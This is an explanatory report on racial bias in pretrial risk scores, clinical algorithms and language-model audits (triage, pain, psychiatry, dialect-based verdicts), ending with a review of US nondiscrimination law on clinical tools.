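If judges override a score because they know something important that it leaves out, overrides should improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using data from a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to use a pretrial score. For each judge, they compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share expected if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Keeping the number the same matters because a judge who releases more people will usually see a larger share of them miss court or be arrested again, however good the judge's predictions are.

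When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges made the results worse. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who improved on the algorithm did so in both accuracy and fairness.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, as far as the records showed, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important to their bail decisions than the stronger judges did. The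 stronger judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

These results support limiting overrides, at least by the weaker judges. But the study measured only how well overrides prevented misconduct before trial, which is what judges in that city are supposed to consider under bail law. Judges have other aims at sentencing. In Virginia, young people had high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points compared with older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A rule against overrides would have stopped judges from favouring white defendants with high scores, but it would also have sent many more young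 people to jail or prison.

Simulations in the 2019 paper suggested that full compliance might also have slightly widened racial gaps, but this result was not robust. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

### Courts where the score changed little

A randomised experiment is the strongest test of whether a score changes racial gaps, because it separates the effect of the score from everything else happening in a court. Researchers ran the first such trial of a modern risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judicial officer at the first hearing received the defendant's PSA scores and a bail recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and decided without them if it ended in an odd digit.

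Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases to test whether the officer treated white and non-white men differently when the men would have behaved the same way after release. They estimated which defendants would stay out of trouble whatever the decision, which would get into trouble only if released on easy terms, and which would do so regardless. Giving the officer the PSA made no significant difference to racial gaps within these groups. It may have widened the gap between men and women, by making decisions more lenient for women and harsher for riskier men. The data included too few women to compare them by race.

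The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the tool had little effect, though it did change some decisions. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% were released without having to pay when the officer had the PSA, compared with 58% when the officer did not. But the rate of new arrests was almost the same with the PSA (28%) as without it (27%), and the PSA did not significantly change missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

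Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed hearings at similar rates. Bail decisions also seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect score could not have prevented much crime.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the officer's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 75% of cases when the officer saw it and about 70% when the officer did not. Most of the agreement therefore had nothing to do with the tool. Because the score changed so few decisions, the trial cannot show what would happen to racial gaps in a court that followed the score closely.

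Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the PSA's recommendations would have produced more errors than the officer's decisions, especially by requiring cash bail from people who would have committed no crime. The study of the mid-Atlantic city used a different tool and a different test, so this result does not necessarily contradict its finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova's team compared each judge there with an algorithm that released equally many people. The PSA, however, was stricter than the officer. In the cases decided without the PSA, it would have recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the officer imposed it on 25.2%, which accounts for some of the tool's extra errors.

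Judges can also be stricter than the same tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from the case papers alone, without a hearing. Among people the PSA recommended for release without bail, about 20% were released without bail by judges who did not see the recommendation, compared with about 28% by judges who did. Seeing the recommendation made judges more lenient, but they still required bail from most of this group.

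*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The paper attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to how the courts worked. Counties differed in how they handled the reports that judges receive before sentencing, and the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition.

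Other judges selectively cite scores to justify harsher conditions, as Esthappan found in interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. A score could help a judge get through a heavy caseload, in hearings that typically lasted about five minutes, or defend a decision that might attract public criticism. If judges cite high scores and ignore low ones, a tool meant to reduce detention can help justify it. The interviews do not show how often this happens, or whether judges do it more when the defendant is Black.

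Most studies in the wider literature do not find that risk scores harm minority groups. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024) summarises a review of 21 articles on how racial gaps changed when courts and other justice agencies used the scores. Ten found no effect, eight found that gaps shrank, and three found that they may have grown. In one of those three, the longer sentences went to white people on probation. UMass Chan concludes that the evidence favours using the tools.

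That conclusion rests on weak studies. Of the 18 articles that found no harm, only five had strong methods, and many of the rest did not report racial gaps from before the tool was introduced or account for other influences on decisions. A study may also find no effect because nobody used the score, a possibility acknowledged in the review. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The effects may not always be modest, since an official recommendation in Kentucky changed many decisions, at least at first.

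### Clinicians given biased advice

Optum defended Impact Pro partly by saying that doctors had other information too. Albright replies that recommendations can change decisions even when the person deciding has plenty of other information.

In a 2022 study in *Communications Medicine*, Hammaad Adam and colleagues directly tested how biased advice affects racial bias. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical training to read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in mental health emergencies, and to decide whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion. Some participants decided alone, while others received advice from an AI system. For some of those who received advice, the system was biased towards sending the police to African American and Muslim men.

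Participants' choices showed no racial or religious bias when they received no advice. When the biased system recommended an action, both clinicians and non-clinicians sent the police more often to African American and Muslim men. But when it only flagged a risk of violence, their choices stayed unbiased.

Kentucky's judges showed a similar pattern. They already had the risk category, but they changed their decisions when the law added a recommendation. Hospitals might therefore reduce the harm from a biased model by having it report only a risk and letting staff decide what to do. The experiment is only a first test of that idea, because participants read short written cases with no real patient involved and may have been more careful about race than people are in a real emergency.

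Another common proposal is to show clinicians why a model reached its answer, so that they can spot bad answers. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without a model's help, participants were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which was an X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model.

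| Advice shown | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good. Explanations made little difference, and the small improvement they brought with biased models was not statistically significant. The highlighted areas were sometimes irrelevant to the diagnosis, but many participants did not act on this warning sign. Two-thirds did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. These results are a problem for laws that rely on people to catch a model's mistakes.

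The study did not test racial bias, so it cannot show whether clinicians would notice a model that treated Black patients differently. Racial bias could be harder to notice than the bias in the experiment, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time has no patient of another race for comparison.

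## Do language models treat patients and defendants differently by race?

Language models can change their answers when only a person's race changes, but the direction of the change depends on the task and on how the prompt conveys race. When a prompt states that an emergency patient is Black, models have tended to recommend slightly more urgent care. In a small study of psychiatric cases, they often proposed worse treatment for Black patients, while a large audit of pain treatment found almost no effect of race. The clearest bias against Black people appears when the prompt contains African American English. In experiments with hypothetical trials, published in 2024, models convicted speakers of that dialect and chose the death penalty for them more often. Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments on written cases, not from tools that hospitals or courts were using.

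### How the counterfactual test works

In a counterfactual test, researchers give a model the same case twice and change only the person's race, name or dialect. A consistent difference between the answers must therefore come from that change. The method comes from hiring studies, in which researchers sent employers identical CVs under typically white or typically Black names and counted the replies.

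A difference between a model's answers is evidence of racial bias only if it is consistent, because language models generate text partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a model rates the urgency of 1,000 emergency cases, once with a Black patient and once with a white one, and the two ratings differ in 80 cases. If the rating also changes in 75 cases when researchers run the white version twice, most of the 80 differences are probably noise. Random differences should go both ways about equally often. If the Black patient gets the more urgent rating in 40 of the 80 cases and the white patient in the other 40, race has no overall effect. A split of 60 to 20 would be evidence of an overall effect.

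Young and Matthews point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) that few audits report the noise floor, the rate at which a model's answers change when the prompt stays the same. They cite a study in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs.

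Noise can be a problem even when group averages barely differ. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models decide consumers' complaints about financial companies, with each complaint rewritten in the styles of people of different ages, education and social status. The study did not cover race. Groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often they got money, but two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. A comparison of group averages would miss most of this arbitrariness.

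The way researchers signal race also affects the result. Stating it outright is simple, but developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, so the test may miss a bias that appears with subtler cues. Names are closer to the cues in a real record, but they also suggest age, class and region. In Young and Matthews' audit, the model gemma3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. Most of the gap came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker on a 10-point scale, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, the test would have seemed to show a bias against white men.

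Even a reliable gap does not show which patient got the better answer. If a model sends a Black patient to the emergency department and tells an otherwise identical white patient to wait, either answer could be wrong. Exam questions avoid this problem because they have known answers. Young and Matthews cite one such test, FairMedQA, on which twelve models' accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. For decisions about real patients, researchers often have to compare the model's answers with the decisions of doctors or nurses, which may also be biased.

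### Emergency and psychiatric cases

The largest test of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget. Each case came in 32 versions, one that didn't identify the patient and 31 that varied details such as race, income, housing, gender and sexual orientation. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about how urgent the case was, which tests and treatments to offer, and whether the patient needed a mental health evaluation.

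The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health evaluations for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. It also reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple statistical tests. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

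More care is not always better, since an unnecessary mental health evaluation can delay the right diagnosis and an invasive procedure carries risks. The recommendations also departed from what doctors would have advised, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. But this bias toward more care differs from that of Impact Pro, which gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients.

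A smaller study of psychiatric care, *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), found that language models often proposed worse treatment when a case indicated that the patient was Black, though their diagnoses changed little. It tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical model that can run on a hospital's own computers, on ten cases written for the study and covering five diagnoses. Each case came in three versions: one with no sign of race, one with a name common among Black Americans, and one with the same name and a statement that the patient was African American. Two psychologists compared the answers and scored them for bias.

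TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* reports that ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left out medication for a patient with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) when the case stated the patient's race, but recommended it when the case gave no sign of race. For depression, Claude suggested guardianship (having someone else make decisions for the patient) only when the case stated that the patient was Black. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least.

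These differences could be serious for a patient, but the study cannot show how often they would occur. The psychologists scored 120 answers from four models, each given three versions of each of ten cases, so each model apparently answered each version only once. A model that omits the medication in one answer might include it if asked again. The scores also depended on the psychologists' judgement. The study does not measure the size of the bias, but it is a good reason to test psychiatric advice on a larger scale.

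In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers consumers' questions about their health. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes a test conducted within days of the launch, using 960 prompts built from 60 short cases. The researchers varied race, gender, barriers to getting care, and whether the prompt included a sentence meant to sway the answer.

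In clear cases where the patient needed to see a doctor within two days or go straight to an emergency department, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 17.0% of prompts about Black patients (19 errors) and 14.3% of prompts that stated no race (16 errors). With so few errors, the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with Black patients having anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds of an error. No prompt stated that a patient was white.

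Other failures were much larger. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 answers about worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but never did so for classic emergencies such as stroke. In borderline cases, adding the sentence meant to sway the answer raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The test was too small to settle whether race affected these errors.

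### Pain treatment and the noise floor

Pain is a natural place to look for racial bias because doctors have no objective measure of it and have long undertreated it in Black patients. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of the white medical students and junior doctors believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. A language model could learn the same pattern from medical and everyday writing. Older models apparently did, since tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found that treatment differed by race and gender.

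Young and Matthews tested whether newer models still do this. They first gave six cases of acute pain to four small models that hospitals can run themselves, then extended the test to 17 models, some with several settings, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight identities, combining four races and both sexes. Some prompts stated the patient's race, while others gave only a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and the researchers compared each answer with the one for a white man with the same symptoms.

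In an early trial, when a case included the patient's own pain rating, the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. They could hardly show bias, because they were copying the rating instead of judging the pain. Other audits could have the same flaw. The researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a broken leg.

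None of the 1,386 comparisons in the extended study showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest gap in pain ratings was 0.17 points. In the typical comparison, changing the patient's identity altered the answer about half a percentage point more often than running the same prompt again.

The small gaps that appeared mostly favoured Black patients. When the prompt stated the patient's race, 15 of 17 model configurations rated Black patients' pain higher on average than white patients', typically by 0.03 points. When only the patient's name signalled race, 12 of 17 did so, typically by 0.02 points. Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected only for the tests within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, when set to reason before answering, offered an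 opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

The choice of model mattered far more. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Running one model at a different numerical precision and through a different provider changed that rate by about 25 percentage points. A hospital that tests one version of a model therefore cannot assume the result holds for another version or setting.

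The evidence on opioids is weaker than the evidence on pain ratings. The six-case study could not rule out racial differences of about 20 percentage points in recommendations for strong opioids. In the larger set, nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid in at least 95% of answers, so they could hardly have offered one more often to other patients. The researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, and the three commercial models were smaller versions, not their developers' strongest. The models gave short answers in a fixed format, so the results may not hold for long medical notes. But the results make it unlikely that these models rate Black patients' pain substantially lower in simple cases.

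### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before giving a single answer, in the hope that the group will correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this removes racial gaps. They built 120 emergency cases from real hospital records and gave them to teams of five AI agents, with the same model running all five. Each team rated the patient's urgency on a five-level scale and decided on tests, admission, pain relief and mental health referral.

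The researchers tried five models and four ways of arranging the discussion. In one, every agent read all the others' answers, while in another, each agent read only the previous agent's answer. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated Black patients as more urgent on average than otherwise identical white patients. In the other three, there was no difference.

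The gaps were small, averaging between 0.019 and 0.069 levels depending on the combination. This is equivalent to moving 2 to 7 of every 100 Black patients up one level. For example, before any discussion, changing the patient's race altered the rating from one model, Qwen3, in 105 of 1,440 comparisons. The Black patient got the more urgent rating in 80 of these and the white patient in 25. Random variation could explain many of the 105 changes, but is unlikely to explain such an uneven split.

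The 60 runs are not fully independent because they all used the same 120 cases. The average gap equals about five patients moving up one level in each run, so a few cases could explain much of the pattern. Wang and colleagues also present their results as descriptive estimates, without significance tests. Still, the direction of the gap matches the findings of Omar's team and the small shifts in the pain audit.

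Discussion did not remove the gap because the agents shared the same tendency. In one case, three of the five agents first rated the Black patient one level more urgent than the white patient, while the other two gave both patients the same rating. After one round of discussion, those two switched to the majority's view. Reading the agents' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. In one set of runs, the agents wrote 1,983 explanations for cases in which the Black and white patients received different ratings, and none mentioned race.

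Wang and colleagues argue that the extra urgency does harm even though it favours Black patients, since it takes limited staff time away from others and can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions. The hospital's records contain some evidence for this, as all five models exceeded the hospital's urgency rating more often for Black patients than for white patients. But the models generally rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so some of the extra urgency corrected an error. Four of the five were slightly more accurate for Black patients as a result.

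### Invented patients and old formulas

Counterfactual tests measure how a model treats a patient whose race the researchers have chosen, but researchers can also let the model choose the race. For *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Docking, Li and colleagues asked two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to write 36,000 descriptions of US patients with 18 medical conditions. They then compared the racial makeup of these patients with published figures for each condition. For example, if 60% of a model's patients with HIV were Black and the true share was 40%, the model overrepresented Black patients by 20 percentage points.

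| | GPT-4 (earlier study) | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median overrepresentation of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |
| Conditions where at least one race was off by more than 20 points | 67% | 78% | 89% |

The models overrepresented Black patients most clearly in conditions with a stereotyped link to race, such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. In a sample of 20 descriptions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often included claims that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but no figures. The model may have been describing a supposedly typical patient instead of drawing patients in proportion to their real numbers. If Black people have a disease at twice the rate of white people in a country where white people greatly outnumber them, most patients will still be white. A model that always picks the group with the highest rate will therefore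 overrepresent Black patients.

A medical school that used such cases for teaching would give its students a distorted picture of who gets these diseases, which could make them slower to suspect lupus in a white patient, for instance. Distorted cases do not mean that the models would treat a real patient badly, and the comparison with GPT-4 relies on an earlier study with different prompts.

Earlier chatbots made more direct errors. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. All four repeated some debunked ideas, including the old race-adjusted kidney formula, though their answers varied between runs. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes another early study in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of white patients and up to 62.3% of Black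 patients. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients, which resembles the spending gap that skewed Impact Pro's results.

### Stigmatising words in medical notes

A model that ignores a patient's stated race may still respond to how a doctor describes the patient. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage in which stigmatising language led models to recommend less aggressive treatment, and the effect grew with the amount of such language. Another audit, which used patients' actual outcomes, found that models wrongly lowered or raised patients' priority because of psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use. The patient's race, language and insurance had no harmful effect in that audit.

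If doctors use stigmatising words more often about Black patients, those words can act as a proxy for race. The evidence that doctors do this is mixed. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* examined real notes on psychiatric patients in an emergency department. The share of negative sentences in a patient's notes was the strongest predictor of a schizophrenia diagnosis, even after the researchers accounted for race, sex and known risk factors. Black patients' notes had a higher proportion of negative sentences, but Asian patients and patients of "some other race" had the largest number.

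That study examined clinicians' notes, not a language model. It also cannot show that negative wording led to the diagnosis, since doctors may write more negatively about patients with more severe symptoms. But a model that summarises such notes or suggests a diagnosis from them would receive the negative wording along with the medical facts. A counterfactual test that changes only the patient's stated race would not detect the resulting bias, because the same negative wording would appear in both versions.

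### Dialect and invented trials

The main evidence about defendants also concerns wording. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how 12 versions of five language models judged people who wrote in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The prompts never mentioned race. The study used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The study also compared separate sets of tweets in each dialect with different meanings.

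In the first trial experiment, the researchers told the models that a person was accused of an unspecified crime and gave a tweet as the only evidence. They checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to "convicted" or "acquitted". The models chose conviction for 68.7% of the tweets in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. In the second experiment, the person had committed first-degree murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and death. They chose death for 27.7% of the tweets in African American English and 22.8% of those in standard English.

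In 1,000 such cases, the dialect would lead to about 66 more convictions or 49 more death sentences. There is little doubt about the right answer in these cases, unlike in medical triage. A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime in either dialect, so any difference in outcomes between the dialects is an error.

Dialect revealed the models' prejudice much more clearly than direct questions did. When researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated them with positive words such as "brilliant". But when the models were given only text in African American English, their strongest associations were negative, such as "lazy". Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, improved the models' stated views but not their reactions to dialect. Larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced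 against its speakers.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors. Neither produced the same pattern, so a general bias against dialects or mistakes cannot fully explain the result.

These were experiments, and none of the models was a court system. Judges don't decide cases from a single tweet, and Atkinson and Casagrande's review found no language models among US court risk tools. The models are also old by late 2026 standards, and some, such as GPT-2, were never suitable for giving legal advice. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate conviction rates in real courts. They do suggest a risk if, for instance, a probation office used a model to assess or summarise defendants' writing.

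Newer studies have found the same prejudice in current models, though they did not repeat the invented trials. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated writers of African American English as less educated, less professional in tone and less employable, though the difference in employability was statistically significant in only 14. Sixteen models rated the writers as less intelligent, and the difference was significant in 11. Conventions about formal writing might partly explain the lower ratings for professional tone, but dialect is not evidence of low intelligence.

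*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) extends Hofmann's method and finds more bias when a model compares speakers of two dialects directly. Ranking job applicants or defendants against each other could therefore produce larger gaps than rating them separately. It is still unknown whether the newest models would convict speakers of African American English more often, but the prejudice behind the 2024 result persists.

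The way developers train models may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research showing that the filters developers use to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. Developers then often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the main model's answers and steer it towards those people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately for texts in African American English than for texts in white mainstream English. They often gave the dialect lower scores and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user wrote in the dialect.

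### What the remedies fixed

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to avoid bias or ignore irrelevant details about the patient. In Omar's study, changing the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases but not in the rest. Doctors often follow biased recommendations, so a partial fix could still leave some patients with the wrong care.

Wang and colleagues tested several remedies on their teams of models. One was an instruction to be fair, given to the agent that combined the team's answers. Another removed every mention of race from the material that agent read, and a third was an instruction to every agent to recognise and correct its own bias. The table gives the average gap across all 20 combinations, calculated from the study's results.

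| Remedy | Average extra urgency for Black patients |
|---|---|
| None | 0.044 levels |
| Fairness instruction at the final step | 0.045 levels |
| No mention of race at the final step | 0.044 levels |
| Every agent told to correct its own bias | 0.071 levels |

Removing race at the final step came too late, because the other agents had already given Black patients more urgent ratings. Asking every agent to correct itself made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. The study does not establish why, but a prompt about bias may make the model focus more on the patient's race and compensate further in the same direction.

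Removing race from the case before any agent read it eliminated the gap, with little change in accuracy. The gap was bound to disappear in the experiment because the Black and white versions became identical. In a real record, the patient's name, address or way of speaking could still reveal race, and the doctor's choice of words could still affect the answer.

The researchers proposed giving each of the five agents a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, or of no stated race. When every agent could read all the others' answers, the gap between the agents that saw the Black and white versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the original teams' gap. When each agent read only the previous agent's answer, the gap grew in three of the five models. The method also measures disagreement inside the team, since the team gives one answer for all versions of the patient. Nobody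 has shown that this answer would be better for real patients.

Stronger reasoning has not eliminated the bias either. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented patients' race at least as often as GPT-4 had. In the pain audit, turning on a model's reasoning mode changed its overall ratings more than it changed the gaps between groups.

Another option is retrieval, in which software finds relevant medical sources and adds them to the prompt. This should help most when the model's knowledge is out of date. For example, a current guideline could replace the race-adjusted kidney formula. It is less clear that retrieval would help with triage, because a model can be given the correct guideline and still apply it differently to Black and white patients. Neither Wang's team nor Young and Matthews tested retrieval.

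A developer could try to reduce dialect bias by having one model rewrite every text in the same neutral style before another model judges it. Priest tried this with consumer complaints. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social status gap by 87%, but it reversed two of the gaps in another model and did not make individual decisions more stable. Rewriting can also change the facts. Two other models checked the rewrites that Priest had used to vary the writers' styles, and one judged that 3.3% contained a material change, while the other judged that 11.7% did. Priest did not test African American English, and in a criminal case a small change to a defendant's statement could alter its meaning.

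## What does US law require of clinical algorithms?

US law forbids hospitals that take federal money from discriminating by race. Since May 2025, a federal rule has also required them to look for clinical tools that use race and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. That rule is still in force, but in July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) dropped its ban on practices that unintentionally harm one racial group. Around the end of 2026, makers of certified health software will also no longer have to tell hospitals how their predictive tools work. A formula that uses race openly is therefore easier to challenge under federal law than a score like Impact Pro, which did not use race.

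### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race, even without any wish to harm them. The old kidney formula is a clinical example because it raised the estimated kidney function of patients recorded as Black.

Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a group caused by a neutral rule, whatever the intent. Impact Pro is a clear example. Disparate-impact cases usually depend on whether a practice causes such harm, whether the organisation has a good enough reason for the practice, and whether an alternative would serve the same purpose with less harm.

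Even with Impact Pro, proving harm would take some care. A claimant would have to compare equally sick patients, because selection rates alone made the score look favourable to Black patients. The hospital could reply that the programme was meant to save money. The claimant's best answer would be the researchers' experiment with other labels. A model trained to predict chronic conditions selected far more Black patients and captured almost as much avoidable cost. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, a court would not have to consider that alternative.

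### The 2024 rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) applied that ban to clinical tools in 45 CFR 92.210. This provision covers hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal funds, state insurance exchanges, and HHS itself. HHS also began to count payments under Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services, as federal funding, so the provision also covers doctors who receive no other federal money. It covers a software developer only if Section 1557 applies to the developer itself.

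The provision applies to "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that supports clinical decisions. That includes paper flowcharts, equations, risk scores, AI, and the software insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. It excludes tools for billing, scheduling, fraud detection or staffing, unless they influence clinical decisions that affect patients' care.

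Hospitals have three duties under 92.210:

- They must not discriminate through their use of such tools. This duty began on July 5, 2024.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This duty is ongoing and began on May 1, 2025.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. This duty also began on May 1, 2025.

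HHS said it may judge whether an organisation has made a reasonable effort to identify tools by considering its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customised it, what the developer disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation has a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer would have to do more than a small practice. Hospitals do not have to obtain a tool's training data, but if a hospital has reason to believe that a tool uses race, or should know that it could discriminate, it should check public sources or ask the developer.

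HHS also made it harder for hospitals to claim they didn't know about problems with the best-known formulas. When it proposed the rule in 2022, it listed tools that might discriminate by race, including those for kidney function, lung function, heart failure, vaginal birth after a caesarean, and breast cancer risk. It expects hospitals to learn about other problems from medical journals, professional associations and reliable news reports.

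The rule does not prescribe how to reduce the risk. For the kidney formula, HHS suggested switching to the version without race. For other tools, a hospital might train staff, write a policy on when to use the tool, or monitor its results. HHS also distinguished between inputs. It called race "highly suspect" but thought age more likely to have a sound clinical purpose, so a hospital may be able to justify an age variable by pointing to the medical evidence.

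Hospitals and doctors objected that they had not designed these tools and could not audit them all. Some asked for protection from liability when they used a tool as intended, and others asked that manufacturers bear the liability. HHS refused both requests but adopted the "reasonable efforts" standard and delayed the last two duties. Other commenters wanted hospitals to tell patients which tools they used, since patients could not otherwise know that a tool had discriminated against them. HHS called this good practice but declined to require it, citing the cost and how often hospitals change their tools.

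The duty to identify tools covers only those whose inputs directly measure a protected trait. Hospitals do not have to search their software for proxies such as ZIP codes or past spending, because HHS decided there were too many possible proxies for hospitals to find them all. Using a proxy to discriminate is still illegal, and HHS told hospitals to be cautious with tools known to contain one.

Impact Pro would fall only partly into this gap, because it used age and sex and a hospital would therefore have to identify it. The third duty then requires reasonable efforts to mitigate "the risk of discrimination" from the tool. It does not limit this to discrimination by age or sex, so the hospital arguably must also look for racial bias. HHS's explanation supports a narrower reading, because it ties the effort required partly to the input in question.

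### What the court removed in Tennessee v. Kennedy

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, decided on October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule. The court held that HHS had exceeded its authority by treating gender identity discrimination as a form of sex discrimination. HHS listed the voided provisions in a June 2026 Federal Register notice, and section 92.210 is not among them. The listed provisions are void only where they extend sex discrimination to gender identity. According to the notice, the rest of the rule remains in force, so the ruling did not change hospitals' duties on race and clinical tools.

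### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. From December 1964, federal regulations under Title VI also banned practices that had a discriminatory effect. In 2001, the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue to enforce these regulations, so only the government could bring a Title VI case about unintended effects.

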